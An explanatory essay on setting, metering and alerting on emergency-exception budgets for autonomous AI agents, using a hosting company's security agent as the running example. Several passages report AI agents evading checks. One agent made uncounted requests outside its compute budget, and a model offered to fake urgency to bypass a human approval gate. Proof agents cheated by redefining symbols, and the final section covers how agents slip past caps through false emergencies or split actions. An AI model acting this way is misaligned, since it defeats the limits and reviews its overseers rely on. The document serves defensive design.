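If an agent gains 10 points by calling an incident "critical" instead of "serious" and the penalty is 100 points, then twenty agents require more than two audits, because with two or fewer, all of them claim "critical".

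In the model in *Ending Wasteful Year-End Spending* (Siemroth 2022), an organisation decides in advance what share of an unspent budget its agent may keep for the next year and which amounts of spending it will audit. Only the agent knows how much it needs, and it can misuse the money. The best rules in this model let the agent carry over a share of what it hasn't spent. The hosting company could likewise give its agent a smaller monthly allowance and still have a reserve for outbreaks, but it would have to include the reserve when calculating the worst case. With an allowance of three cut-offs and up to two carried over, the worst case is five cut-offs in a month, or €100,000.

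An AI agent doesn't pay fines, so the company can't assume that audits deter it. The company would have to estimate the expected harm from misuse of a spare exception, using the agent's error rate in tests and the chance that somebody hijacks it. Audits can still reduce that harm if engineers use them to fix the cause of a mistake before the agent repeats it. This is a reason to start with a small budget and increase it once the fixes have had time to work.

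### Starting without a record

A company that has just deployed its agent may have seen no emergencies, but it can still estimate an upper limit on how often they happen. If emergencies arrive independently at a rate of *λ* a month, the chance of *n* quiet months in a row is *e*<sup>−*λn*</sup>. That chance is 5% when *λ* is about 3/*n*, and lower for any higher rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler couldn't exclude a failure rate of 1.3%. This is the same kind of bound, slightly more cautious than the 1% that the rule of three would give.

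The company can put this upper limit into the newsvendor rule in place of the rate it doesn't know.

| Quiet months so far | Upper limit on emergencies per month | Budget under the newsvendor rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 1 |

With these costs, the rule would reduce the budget to zero only after almost six and a half quiet years. In the first month, the rule gives a budget of six, but the limit on harm allows only four, so the budget is four.

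Clustering makes this calculation unreliable too. After twelve quiet months, the company can say that *outbreaks* probably happen less than once every four months, but it knows nothing about their size, so a budget of one may be far too small. The calculation also fails if the months only looked quiet because the agent missed intrusions and so used no exceptions.

Salim and colleagues mention an easy way to learn what users need for ordinary work, which is to give them a very large budget and see how much is left at the end of each period. This is a poor way to start an emergency budget, because the company would be exposed to the greatest loss in the months when it knows least about its agent. After a month without emergencies, the whole budget would be unspent and the company would have learned very little.

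The hosting company could instead test different budgets on past events. Parkinson and colleagues propose replaying records of both harmless tasks and attacks, and adjusting the settings until harmless tasks rarely have to go to the owner while a hijacked agent uses up its budget early. No setting will be best at both, so they would show each owner several settings with different trade-offs and let the owner choose. The company could replay two years of old intrusions and count how many would have gone unanswered with budgets of three, four and five. It could also run the agent for a few weeks with the exception disabled and log every cut-off the agent asks for, which would show its false alarms before they affected any customers.

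### Changing the budget or the ordinary limits

According to Salim and colleagues, an administrator has set the budget for everyday access too high if staff have money left at the end of a period, and too low if they run out early without any sign of misuse.

Unused exceptions are a misleading sign that a budget for emergencies is too large. If emergencies occur independently and average two a month, a budget of five leaves three exceptions unused in the average month and all five unused in about one month in seven. The company should expect a reserve to go partly unused. If it cut the budget after every quiet month, it would have too few exceptions when the next bad month came.

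Running out is more informative, but even a well-chosen budget runs out occasionally. If the company's estimate of two emergencies a month is right, there is an 18% chance that at least one month in a year will have more emergencies than its five exceptions can cover. The chance of two or more such months is only 1.6%. One shortfall is a reason to look at the records, and a second within the year is a good reason to think emergencies are more frequent, or more clustered, than the company assumed.

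When the company has few records, a single event should count for more. After twelve months without an emergency, the upper limit was 0.25 emergencies a month. With one emergency in those months, the limit would have been about 0.4, and the rule would have given a budget of two instead of one. The company should also recalculate whenever the costs change, for instance when it takes on a hospital that can't be offline for ten hours.

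Before raising the budget, the operator should find out what used up the old one. If the agent used it on false alarms, a larger budget would mostly let it act on more of them, so the operator should improve the detector first. Basing the new budget only on uses that a reviewer found justified also gives the agent less to gain by inflating its demand.

If most of the uses were justified, the ordinary limits may be too strict. The reason for an exception was that the owner couldn't foresee when the agent would need it. After the agent has made the same justified cut-off twenty times in a year, the owner can foresee another and write a rule for it that is much narrower than the exception. If most of those intrusions began on a single machine, the company could let the agent isolate one machine at any time and keep the exception for cutting off a customer's whole network. It might also find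 that all twenty intruders used stolen passwords, and that a second login step for customers would help more than any change to the agent's permissions.

A power that an agent uses often may still be unsafe for it to hold all the time. In the proposal by Parkinson and colleagues, a separate policy can forbid an agent from permanently holding a power that it may borrow for a few minutes. The review also proposes removing ordinary permissions that the agent hasn't used for a while. Otherwise, additions that each seemed reasonable can add up to far more authority than the agent needs.

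Once the company moves an action into the ordinary limits, the emergency budget of €80,000 a month no longer covers it. If isolating one machine costs a customer up to €1,000, a hijacked agent could isolate two hundred machines in a night and cost customers up to €200,000 without using an exception. The new permission therefore needs its own rate limit. The company can set this limit with much better data than it had for the exception, because it now has a record of a year of justified uses.

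## Alerts while the budget is running down

Even a well-chosen budget of five cut-offs a month will sometimes run out, and the hosting company's engineers need a warning before it does. If they hear only once the budget is empty, the intruder may already be moving to another customer, and the agent can no longer stop him. An earlier warning gives the engineers time to take over, or to stop an agent that is cutting off customers with no intruder.

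Companies that run large web services have the same problem with failures. They often set a target, called a service-level objective (SLO), for the share of requests that must succeed. If the target is 99.9% over 30 days, the 0.1% of requests that may fail is the "error budget". Google's *How to alert on SLOs* says it is impractical to wait until this budget is gone before alerting engineers, because they need advance notice to keep the service within it.

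### Burn rates

Google's detailed advice comes from its workbook on site reliability engineering, the work of keeping such services running. The chapter Google's *Alerting on SLOs* defines the burn rate as how fast a service spends its error budget, relative to the pace that would just use it up by the end of the period. At a burn rate of 1, a 30-day budget lasts 30 days. At 2 it lasts 15 days, and at 10 it lasts three. In general,

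burn rate = share of budget spent × length of period / length of window.

A 30-day period has 720 hours, so spending 2% of the budget in one hour is a burn rate of 0.02 × 720 = 14.4. At that pace the budget would last 50 hours.

A service whose only alert goes off at a burn rate of 36 (5% of the budget in an hour) could run at 35 and exhaust its budget in 20.5 hours without triggering the alert. Google therefore recommends three alerts as a starting point.

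| Alert | Budget spent | Long window | Short window | Burn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page | 2% | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 14.4 |
| Page | 5% | 6 hours | 30 minutes | 6 |
| Ticket | 10% | 3 days | 6 hours | 1 |

A page interrupts somebody immediately, while a ticket can wait until the next working day. Each alert goes off only when the burn rate is above the threshold in both windows. The long window shows that the spending is large enough to matter, and the short window shows that it is continuing. With the one-hour window alone, the first alert could continue for an hour after the problem ended, but the five-minute window stops it after five minutes. The chapter's sample configuration also includes a fourth alert, a ticket for a burn rate of 3 over both 24 hours and two hours.

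### Too few exceptions for percentages

These thresholds suit a service that handles so many requests that one failure hardly matters. With a budget of five cut-offs, each one uses 20% of the budget. That is a burn rate of 144 over an hour, ten times the threshold for a page, and still 2 over three days. The first cut-off of the month would set off every alert in the table, so engineers would learn from the alerts only that the agent had used an exception.

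Google warns about this problem for services with little traffic. If a service gets ten requests an hour and has a 99.9% target, one failed request uses 13.9% of the month's error budget and would immediately trigger a page. The burn rate over that hour is 100, though the chapter gives 1,000, apparently by mistake. The suggested remedies include generating artificial requests and monitoring several small services together. Neither helps much here, because staged drills, the equivalent of artificial requests, would not show how fast real emergencies were using the budget, and monitoring forty agents together does not add to the five cut-offs they share.

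Alerts based on the total spent come too late. *SPOQ* (2026), a system for coordinating software-writing agents, recommends a warning when an agent has used 80% of its limit, a slowdown at 90% and a halt at 100%. With a budget of five cut-offs, the warning would come after the fourth, and the slowdown and halt would both come after the fifth. If an intruder reached a new customer every few minutes, the engineers would have only minutes after the warning before the budget ran out.

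Burn rates are more useful for a budget with many small charges, such as the 600-unit permission budget that drains by the minute.

### A notice every time and an alarm for clusters

For rare exceptions, the simplest rule is to notify someone of every use. Google's chapter also says it may make sense to investigate every failure when each request is valuable and nobody will retry it. With two real emergencies and one mistake a month, the hosting company's engineers would get about three notices, far fewer than the override logs that overwhelmed reviewers in Norwegian hospitals. Each notice should go to more than one person, since the agent may have acted because the engineer on call wasn't answering.

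Several uses close together call for a louder alarm. If real emergencies arrive independently at an average of two a month (one-fifteenth of an emergency a day), the Poisson formula puts the chance of three or more on a given day at about 1 in 21,000, or about once in 58 years. Since an outbreak can run past midnight, the meter should count uses in any 24 hours instead of by calendar day, which makes such a chance cluster about three times as common.

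| Uses | By chance, with two a month | By chance, with three a month |
|---|---|---|
| Two within an hour | once in 15 years | once in 7 years |
| Two within 24 hours | once in 8 months | once in 3 or 4 months |
| Three within 24 hours | once in 19 years | once in 6 years |
| Three within seven days | once in 6 months | once in 2 months |

The last column adds one false alarm a month. Two uses within an hour and three within 24 hours are both good alarm triggers, because either would rarely happen by coincidence.

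The meter should count all the agent's requests, including those the meter refuses. A bucket that holds two cut-offs would never allow a third on the same night, so an alarm that counted only successful uses would miss any further attempts. Podala Narasimha describes a spike in refused calls as a strong sign that someone is feeding an agent hostile instructions. An honest agent would also produce such a spike if an intruder were spreading faster than the agent's budget allowed it to respond.

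The arithmetic shows only that the uses probably have a common cause. It may be a major crisis, such as one intruder moving between customers, or a fault, such as a detector that mistakes a routine backup for an intrusion on every server it checks. Or someone may have hijacked the agent or staged the incidents. The engineers would give the agent more exceptions in the first case, repair the detector in the second and shut the agent down in the third. They can't tell from the alarm alone which response is right, so the alarm should summon people without automatically freezing the budget. If the company's real emergencies come four at a time every two months, the alarm will sound about six times a year, each time for a real crisis.

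The variety of evidence may help the engineers tell these causes apart. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested ways of ranking security alerts on eight sets of data, mostly from test networks with simulated attacks. When they ranked alerts by how many different detection rules had gone off on the same machine or address within an hour, a real alert came above a false one 87% of the time on average. When they ranked by the number of alerts in the same hour, the figure was 72%, no better than ranking by the severity that each rule's author had assigned. In one of the eight sets, counting alerts ranked almost every false alert above the real ones. A harmless misconfiguration can set off one rule hundreds of times, while an attack with several steps tends to set off several rules.

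A weighted combination of five signals reached 92%, but it used alerts from both before and after the one it was ranking. With only earlier alerts, the only ones available to a live alarm, the score fell to 75%. For the hosting company, three cut-offs are more likely to reflect a real attack if they followed a strange login, a new administrator account and a bulk download than if all three followed the same warning, although an outsider who stages an incident can also supply varied evidence.

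### Budget signals and secret thresholds

Salim and colleagues proposed several warning signs to accompany their budgets for hospital staff. An administrator could track the ratio of remaining budget to remaining time, look for abrupt changes in it, and prioritize exceptions with a high price multiplier, which are those furthest from the user's normal work.

The ratio can hide a burst late in the period. Suppose the agent has used none of its five cut-offs after 25 days of a 30-day month. It has 100% of its budget and 17% of its time left, a ratio of 6. If it then makes three cut-offs in one night, the ratio falls to 2.4. That still looks healthy, because any ratio above 1 means the agent is using its budget more slowly than planned. Only the sudden drop shows the burst. Multipliers are easier to apply. A request to delete a database should wake more people than a request to restart a payment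 server, even if it is the first that month.

Salim and colleagues also argue for keeping alarm thresholds secret from users. Someone who knows that an alarm sounds at 80% of the budget can misuse 79% every month. The argument applies to an AI agent trying to avoid attention, or to an intruder who controls one.

The threshold can stay secret while the agent sees its balance, which it needs to save exceptions for worse emergencies. Salim and colleagues add that a visible balance may help an employee notice an impostor, because she can see her budget fall when she has done nothing. The hosting company can't rely on a hijacked agent to report such a drop, so it would need separate software to compare the meter's records with the agent's activity.

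A visible balance can also help an agent find usage that isn't counted. In *RSIGym* (2026), a test environment where agents carry out AI research, one agent found a way to make requests outside its computing budget. It checked its balance before and after, and confirmed from the unchanged balance that the requests weren't counted. A separate monitoring agent reported this, and the researchers stopped the run.

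The hosting company could reasonably show its agent the balance and hide the alarm rule, but with so few exceptions, hiding the rule would achieve little. An alarm on a budget of five can only sensibly go off at the second, third or fourth use, so an agent could guess the threshold. The agent also couldn't hide anything by staying below the threshold if the engineers were notified of every use. Secrecy matters more for budgets with hundreds of small charges, where nobody reads every notice.

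### How many alerts people can handle

Three notices a month won't tire anyone by themselves, but engineers have to notice them among everything else on their screens. At a company that Uetz and colleagues studied, one security tool on 44 servers produced 15,060 alerts in a week. The SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a paper sponsored by a security vendor, cites a 2025 survey in which two-thirds of security teams couldn't keep up and nearly half of all alerts went uninvestigated.

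Doctors have a similar problem with prescription alerts. In *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 76% of the physicians surveyed found the alerts helpful, but 81% felt overwhelmed by the number and 55% admitted dismissing alerts without reading them. When the researchers removed about 13,000 less important alerts a month, prescribing didn't change significantly. This suggests that the removed alerts had little effect on prescribing, though it doesn't show that doctors paid more attention to the remaining ones.

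It is harder to show that false alarms make people worse at spotting real attacks. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) compared two groups of people judging security alerts. In one group 50% of the alerts were false, and in the other 86% were. According to *Cry Wolf* (2020), the experiment had 51 participants, who each judged 50 alerts. The group with more false alarms worked 40% more slowly, and its precision (the share of alerts it called real that were real) was 47% lower. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how many real attacks they caught.

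The fall in precision may have little to do with fatigue. Suppose people in both groups catch 80% of real attacks and wrongly flag 20% of false alarms. Their precision would be 80% with 25 real alerts and 25 false ones, but only 39% with seven real and 43 false, even though they judge each alert equally well. Half of the participants also finished within about 16 minutes, which is too short to show how months of false alarms affect an engineer.

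Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated how fatigue could affect people who approve AI agents' actions. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. When the system sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of dangerous actions got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64% of actions, 42% of dangerous actions got through, even though some of them skipped review. Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, so the simulation shows that extra alerts could make a system less safe, but not how many alerts it would take with real engineers.

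All this supports sending exception notices through a channel that carries little else, such as a dedicated phone number. The company should avoid adding every refused tool call or minor warning to that channel.

### What an alert should contain

Even an engineer with plenty of time can miss a problem if the alert omits the evidence that would reveal it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents writing code. They ran tests and inspected the results but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

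Better information can help people judge alerts. *ContextBuddy* (2025) found that one-time guidance on which details mattered raised people's accuracy in classifying security alerts from 65.4% to 86.5%. An iterative version of the guidance brought no improvement.

For a cut-off, the hosting company's alert might read:

> At 03:12, Agent 7 cut off customer 18's network until 11:12. This was its third cut-off in 40 minutes, each for a different customer. Two of this month's five cut-offs are left. A separate monitor detected suspicious logins on 6 of customer 18's 11 machines. The button below reconnects the network now.

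The alert should include the exact action and its target, because "changed network settings" could describe a harmless adjustment or a complete outage. It should also include the amount deducted from the budget, if that amount varies, along with recent uses and refusals and a way to undo the action. The meter and the monitor can supply all of this without input from the agent.

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes software that could produce such records. The broker holds the passwords for changing a system, so an agent has to go through it. When the broker refuses a request, it writes a signed record of which check failed and why. When it attempts an action, it records the start and end times, the result, any error and, if available, a digital fingerprint of the system's state afterwards. The alert should report the result as well as the request, since the agent may have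 asked for a cut-off that failed and left the intruder connected. He and Yu tested the speed and security of a prototype, but not whether its records help people make better decisions.

The engineer will still want to know why the agent acted. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping a trace of the agent's interactions with its tools, so that a reviewer can judge whether its findings justified the action. The alert can link to that trace and to the agent's explanation, labelled as the agent's. It shouldn't open with the explanation, because the agent may be mistaken or repeating an attacker's words.

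## What happens when the budget is empty

If an agent has a budget of five cut-offs and an intruder reaches eight customers in one night, the agent protects the first five customers before the meter blocks the sixth cut-off. Because intrusions cluster, most of the real emergencies in which a cap blocks a cut-off fall in a few disastrous months, which a larger budget makes rarer but does not eliminate.

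But a faulty detector or a hijacked agent can also use up a budget, so a sixth request doesn't always mean there is a major outbreak. Under the invented figures used to size the budget, a real emergency needs the sixth exception in 1.7% of months if emergencies are independent and in 8.8% if they cluster. Either way, the agent would use a sixth exception on a healthy customer in 9% to 10% of months. A sixth request is therefore genuine about 14% of the time if emergencies are independent and 49% of the time if they cluster. Since refusing a real emergency costs €50,000 and a mistaken cut-off costs €20,000, granting the request pays off if it is more than 29% likely to be genuine.

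On those figures alone, the company should refuse the sixth request in the first case and grant it in the second. It could decide much better with evidence about the sixth customer's machines, so an empty budget is a good time to stop relying on the agent's word.

### Refusing or falling back to a safe state

If the meter blocks further cut-offs once the budget is empty, the agent keeps restarting machines and calling the engineer while the intruder reaches the last three customers. That costs the company €150,000 more than three further cut-offs would have. In return, the company keeps its guarantee that exceptions can cost at most €80,000 a month (five shortened cut-offs at €16,000 each).

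A refusal does less damage if the agent has something else to try. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes a mode in which a second model checks the coding agent's riskier actions in place of the user. When the second model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get around the block. A refusal from the hosting company's meter could similarly include a suggestion to isolate a single machine, which might at least slow the intruder.

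After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode stops the agent and asks the user what to do. If the agent is running without an interface, the process ends because there is nobody to ask. On 10,000 actions from Anthropic's own staff, the checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. If its errors were independent, it would block three harmless actions in a row about once in 16 million tries. A checker that misjudges an action may well misjudge the next attempt too, but three refusals are still a reasonable sign of trouble.

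Repeated refusals are a much weaker sign of misbehavior when an agent's emergency budget is empty. If an intruder reaches three more customers, an honest agent will make three requests, and all of them will be refused. Shutting the agent down at that point would leave nothing to watch the servers or call the engineer. The company should alert more people when refusals repeat, but keep the agent running within its ordinary limits.

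Another response is to put the agent into a safe state. In Sahoo's framework for military agents, a control score between 0 and 1 determines what an agent may do. Below 0.6 it may take only reversible actions, below 0.4 a person must authorise each action, and below 0.2 it does something agreed in advance, such as returning to base or powering down.

The score is the lowest of six measures, one of which is the share of the irreversibility budget that remains. If the hosting company copied this formula, its agent would have 40% of the budget left after the third of its five cut-offs. That would restrict the agent to reversible actions, so it couldn't use the last two. The restriction would start before the dashboard's low-budget alert, which goes off at 30%. An owner who wants the agent to be able to use its whole emergency budget should leave that measure out of the score.

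A company under attack has no safe state as obvious as a drone's, which is to fly home. Under the rule that Parkinson and colleagues propose, an empty budget ends all the agent's borrowed authority. If the agent needs that authority to keep a customer offline, the meter would reconnect all five customers while the intruder was still in their machines. To prevent this, the meter should reserve the charge for a whole outage at the start. When the budget ran out, the agent could then keep the existing cut-offs in place, save the logs and call for help, but the sixth customer would still be exposed.

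### Holding a reserve or going into debt

The company could hold back two of its five cut-offs and release them only if a separate monitor has detected the intruder on the customer's machines. On the night with eight intrusions, the agent would make three cut-offs on its own judgement and two on the monitor's evidence, then run out. The worst case is still €80,000, but someone who hijacks the agent can waste only three cut-offs unless they also fool the monitor. But if the monitor misses a real intruder, the fourth customer gets no protection.

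A reserve that the agent could open just by claiming an emergency would not offer this protection. If the company added two cut-offs in such a reserve to the original five, it would have a budget of seven and a worst case of €112,000.

Alternatively, the meter could let the agent continue but deduct a steeply rising number of exceptions each time. Suppose it deducts two exceptions for the sixth cut-off, four for the seventh and eight for the eighth, and the agent makes up the deficit as its budget refills. The agent can protect all eight customers, but it then has a deficit of 14 exceptions. If it regains one every six days, it will need 84 days to clear the deficit, and the meter would deduct even more for any cut-off before then.

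A rising charge can steer an honest agent towards an action that uses less of the budget, but it won't stop an intruder who has taken over the agent and doesn't care about debt. So the meter needs a limit on debt, which becomes the real budget. Some earlier schemes for human staff could rely on consequences instead. According to the comparison by Parkinson and colleagues, a 2010 scheme punished users who ran out of budget, and the 2013 model for hospital staff flagged them for audit.

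### Asking a person for more

Asking a person may work once the budget is empty, even though nobody was answering when the agent used its exceptions, because five notices have gone out by then. If each had an independent 30% chance of reaching someone (an invented figure), there would be an 83% chance that at least one did. The chance is lower if they all go to one engineer whose phone is silenced.

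In Sahoo's framework, the commander who set a paused agent's budget decides whether to replenish it. The agent must show its planned actions and how much of the budget they would use. The hosting company's agent could likewise name the three customers the intruder is likely to reach next and ask for all three cut-offs together. But if nobody replies, pausing has the same effect as refusing. The drones in Sahoo's worked scenario never come close to using up their budget, so the scenario doesn't test this step.

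Even a person who replies may not look closely at the request. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August. Neither figure proves that users were careless, because most prompts probably concern harmless commands that a careful reviewer would also approve.

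In an experiment described in the August article, each of 1,053 paid testers was asked to approve a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 13.6% of them refused, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Repetition seems to have made them less careful, but they missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

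The testers had no projects of their own at risk, and Anthropic published the results to support making auto mode the default. An engineer whose customers were offline would probably check requests more carefully. Still, the early-session figure suggests that people won't examine top-up requests just because they are rare. A second approver might not help much either. If two people each missed 86.4% of bad requests independently, both would still approve about 75% of them.

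Letting people write their own rules doesn't necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants could require the agent to ask before certain actions. Under these policies, agents took 148 actions that overstepped what they should have done, and users had approved 133 of them when asked. A rule that requires the agent to ask postpones the decision until the prompt arrives, which could be at 3 a.m. for the hosting company.

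### Fewer requests and narrower approvals

Combining related requests lets the engineer make one decision and may reveal a pattern. For example, the engineer might see that three customers the agent wants to cut off share a stolen password, or that they have nothing in common. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented but only 3% of single permission prompts. This is encouraging, though users may have rejected plans because they preferred a different approach, not because they had spotted a danger. The engineer should still be able to approve each cutoff separately, so that one based on a false claim isn't approved along with two based on true ones.

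The approval should cover only what the engineer has seen. Parkinson and colleagues propose a top-up that adds exactly enough budget for the approved requests. It works only for the permissions and resources in those requests, within the same task, and expires when the approved leases end. An agent with permission to cut off customers 6, 7 and 8 tonight could not then use the top-up to cut off customer 9 tomorrow.

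The company also has to decide what happens if nobody answers a request. In the worked example by Parkinson and colleagues, an unanswered request lapses after 30 minutes. An intruder who reaches a new customer every five minutes could reach six more in that time. The company could instead set the meter to open the reserve after ten minutes without a reply, if the monitor confirms the intrusion.

Turan's simulation of tired reviewers is one reason to limit how many requests reach a person. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends capping each reviewer's load by risk level and time period. Above that cap, the system should slow requests, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. Slowing requests is a bad choice during an intrusion, but the company loses little by pausing an agent that tidies old files. The framework also recommends slipping known bad requests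 into the queue to see whether reviewers catch them. A company that grants only a few top-ups a year has hardly any other way to check how well its reviewers catch bad requests.

When several agents put questions to the same person, each has to wait while the person answers the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) therefore recommends coordinating their questions centrally and charging each question for the attention it uses. It also notes that someone who has just become available is likely to stay available, so agents should have their questions prepared by then. The hosting company's agent, for example, should have its whole request ready when the engineer picks up the phone.

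Top-ups need their own limit, or the guarantee on total losses depends entirely on the engineer's judgement. If the company lets her approve at most three more cut-offs in a month, the worst case rises from €80,000 to €128,000. In the earlier simulation of purchasing agents, a similar limited allowance restored most of the blocked orders, but it didn't show whether a tired person would approve the right ones.

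### Leaving protective actions uncapped

An owner could try to avoid the problem by limiting only actions that extend the agent's power, such as opening customers' files or giving itself new permissions. Protective actions, such as pausing a task or isolating a machine, would have no limit, so an empty budget would never block them.

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) includes a brake like this in a design for agents that belong to many owners. Software freezes suspect work even if the people responsible for judging it do nothing. People set the thresholds for a freeze in advance, and the agents can't change them. Automatic freezing makes sense if a mistaken freeze only delays a task.

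For the hosting company, though, cutting off a customer is a protective action. Without a cap, a faulty or hijacked agent could take all forty customers offline in one night, at a cost of up to €640,000. If one of them is a hospital, its staff could lose access to patient records and test results. The engineer can reconnect the network in the morning, but that won't undo any harm to a patient who got the wrong treatment overnight. Lido's emergency pause was also protective, but Lido limited each committee to one use because a pause traps people's money.

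Extending the agent's power can sometimes be the less harmful choice. For example, with brief access to one customer's login records, the agent might find the stolen password and lock a single account instead of cutting off the whole network.

*The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) offers a better test. It sets an AI agent's freedom separately for each kind of action, based on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. In Zeltser's example, an agent that removes phishing emails can safely read every mailbox, but one wrong deletion can permanently destroy a legitimate message. Deletion therefore needs a tighter limit than reading, even though it is the protective action.

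By this test, the hosting company could let its agent pause its own jobs or give up its own permissions as often as it likes. Cutting off the hospital would need a person's approval every time. Waiting is dangerous too, since an intruder might encrypt the hospital's records in the meantime. The company should therefore agree with the hospital beforehand which systems must stay online and which the agent may isolate immediately.

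### Giving agents no exceptions

In the design by He and Yu, agents never have access to break-glass credentials, so they have no budget of emergency exceptions to run out of. In an emergency, a human operator signs an override, and the broker (the software that holds the passwords) checks the signature and carries out the change only if the emergency policy allows it. The broker also raises an alert and keeps a permanent record. A hijacked agent cannot open this route by claiming an emergency.

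An agent with an empty budget can still propose changes, and an automatic check can certify those that meet the owner's rules. The hosting company can make cutting off a customer an ordinary certified action if it can describe the situation in advance, for example an intruder on at least two machines of a customer that can safely go offline. The system is fast enough for this. In tests, the prototype broker typically added 28 milliseconds to a change in a Kubernetes cluster and 137 milliseconds to a firewall change on Amazon's cloud.

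The design fails in an emergency that nobody foresaw if no operator is available to sign. The broker is also a single point of failure because, as He and Yu acknowledge, no agent can make any change while it is down. When the broker lost contact with the service that cancels old certificates, the prototype began rejecting all requests after five seconds. That is the right response to an attacker who tries to reuse an old certificate, but an intrusion or a network fault could break the same connection just when the company needs its agent to act.

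### Giving agents no cap

The case for removing the cap is that a budget can do harm before it is empty. Liu, Li and colleagues (2012) argued in *Beyond Risk-Based Access Control* that schemes that hold people accountable for risky access also discourage them from seeking it when they need it. They proposed instead rewarding users for working to reduce the risk, and reported support for this from studies with people.

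Parkinson and colleagues answer that, under their scheme, an agent with too little budget can ask its owner instead of being refused outright. This helps an agent whose budget is empty, if someone replies. It doesn't help when an agent saves its last exception for a possible worse intrusion while a customer is under attack. The proposed reward isn't an easy substitute either, since an AI agent has no pay to gain.

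Under *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, a section of the US Code of Federal Regulations, a pilot in an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action may deviate from any rule in that part of the regulations, which contains the general rules for flying. The pilot may deviate only as far as the emergency requires, and must send a written report afterwards if the aviation authority asks for one. The section sets no limit on how often a pilot may use this power, so a pilot who has used it twice in a month doesn't have to worry about a quota when another engine fails.

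The rule requires someone to answer for the decision. The pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft and can lose their licence. The pilot's own life doesn't have to be at risk, because the Code of Federal Regulations' *In-flight emergency* gives the same power to people who fly drones from the ground. When an AI agent makes a bad decision, its owner, who may have been asleep at the time, has to answer for it.

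Pilots also qualify before they receive this power, whereas agents have no comparable licence to show that they can recognise an emergency. A pilot's mistake usually affects one aircraft, but a flaw in a model can affect every agent that runs on it at once. A flight also ends within hours, while an agent can keep declaring emergencies for weeks.

Pilots can also usually talk to someone. FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015), from the US aviation authority's manual for pilots, requires a pilot who departs from air traffic control's instructions to tell the controllers as soon as possible and get new instructions. The pilot acts alone only until a controller can help. The hosting company could staff a night desk and give its agent a similar rule. The desk would also remove much of the need for exceptions.

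The company can require a report after every exception, make each exception expire, and test its agent on past intrusions before trusting it. Giving the agent evidence as reliable as a pilot's is much harder. A stranger can't easily make an engine fail or make the instruments show a failure, but anyone who can write to a log the agent reads may be able to convince it that an intrusion is happening. Until the company can rule that out, it has good reason to keep a cap, even though the cap will sometimes block the agent from acting in a real emergency.

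## How an agent can get around its cap

A cap limits only the exceptions that the system counts, and only by the amount it deducts from the budget for each one. An agent can stay within its budget and still do far more than the owner meant to allow, for example by calling routine work an emergency or breaking one large action into small ones.

An agent may get around its cap without intending to. Suppose a hosting company's agent cuts off a customer during a routine backup and reports an intrusion. The agent may have mistaken the backup for an intruder. Its training may have rewarded it for closing alerts, so it cuts off customers whenever doing so closes one. Or it may have recognised the backup and lied, because an outage would help it finish another task. A better detector would fix the mistake, and a different model might fix the habit, but the company needs a check that doesn't depend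 on what the agent says to guard against a lie.

The engineers can't tell from one log entry which of these happened, but they can replay the night with small changes. An agent that misread the backup should make the same mistake whether or not a cut-off helps with its task. If it reports an intrusion only when the cut-off helps, something besides the evidence is affecting the report. The engineers can't use the replay to distinguish a lie from a trained habit, because in both cases the report depends on the reward.

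### Calling routine work an emergency

If a software update needs an approval that won't come until morning, the agent could falsely claim that waiting would expose customers to attack. The cap limits how often the agent can do this, but every false claim leaves one fewer exception for a real intrusion.

In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) print a conversation in which a model proposes something similar. They had given Qwen3.5-35B, an open model, extra training on principles drawn from virtue ethics. Its role was to decide which documents a law firm could release, without a person approving each one. A second model, playing a junior partner, pressed it to accept human approval and finally asked whether it would flag urgent documents to bypass a technical gate. Qwen said it would, for "anything that truly cannot wait for a human click".

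This is weak evidence of false urgency, because the question suggested the idea and an emergency route through an approval gate is reasonable in itself. The answer is still worrying because the model had just refused outright to accept the approvals. The paper doesn't count how often models claimed urgency. It ran each model through 50 such scenarios twice and had another model score, from 1 to 10, how hard the tested model held on to its powers. In the ten scenarios about independence from oversight, the virtue-trained model averaged 6.6, a model trained to be subordinate 5.65, and a model trained only to be helpful 6.15. These differences could be due to chance.

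In a separate test with more runs in the same paper, each model learned from its inbox that a person would now have to approve its actions. The virtue-trained model acted against this decision in 36% of 480 runs, the subordinate one in 14% and the helpful one in 42%. But just arguing with the decision-maker counted as acting against the decision, so these figures are weak evidence of how often the models would have used a false emergency to avoid needing approval.

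An agent can also change what a rule means without changing its wording. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents writing mathematical proofs for an automatic checker. One found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem, which made an unproven conjecture trivially true while its text stayed the same. The hosting company's agent could similarly redefine "intrusion" to include every failed login.

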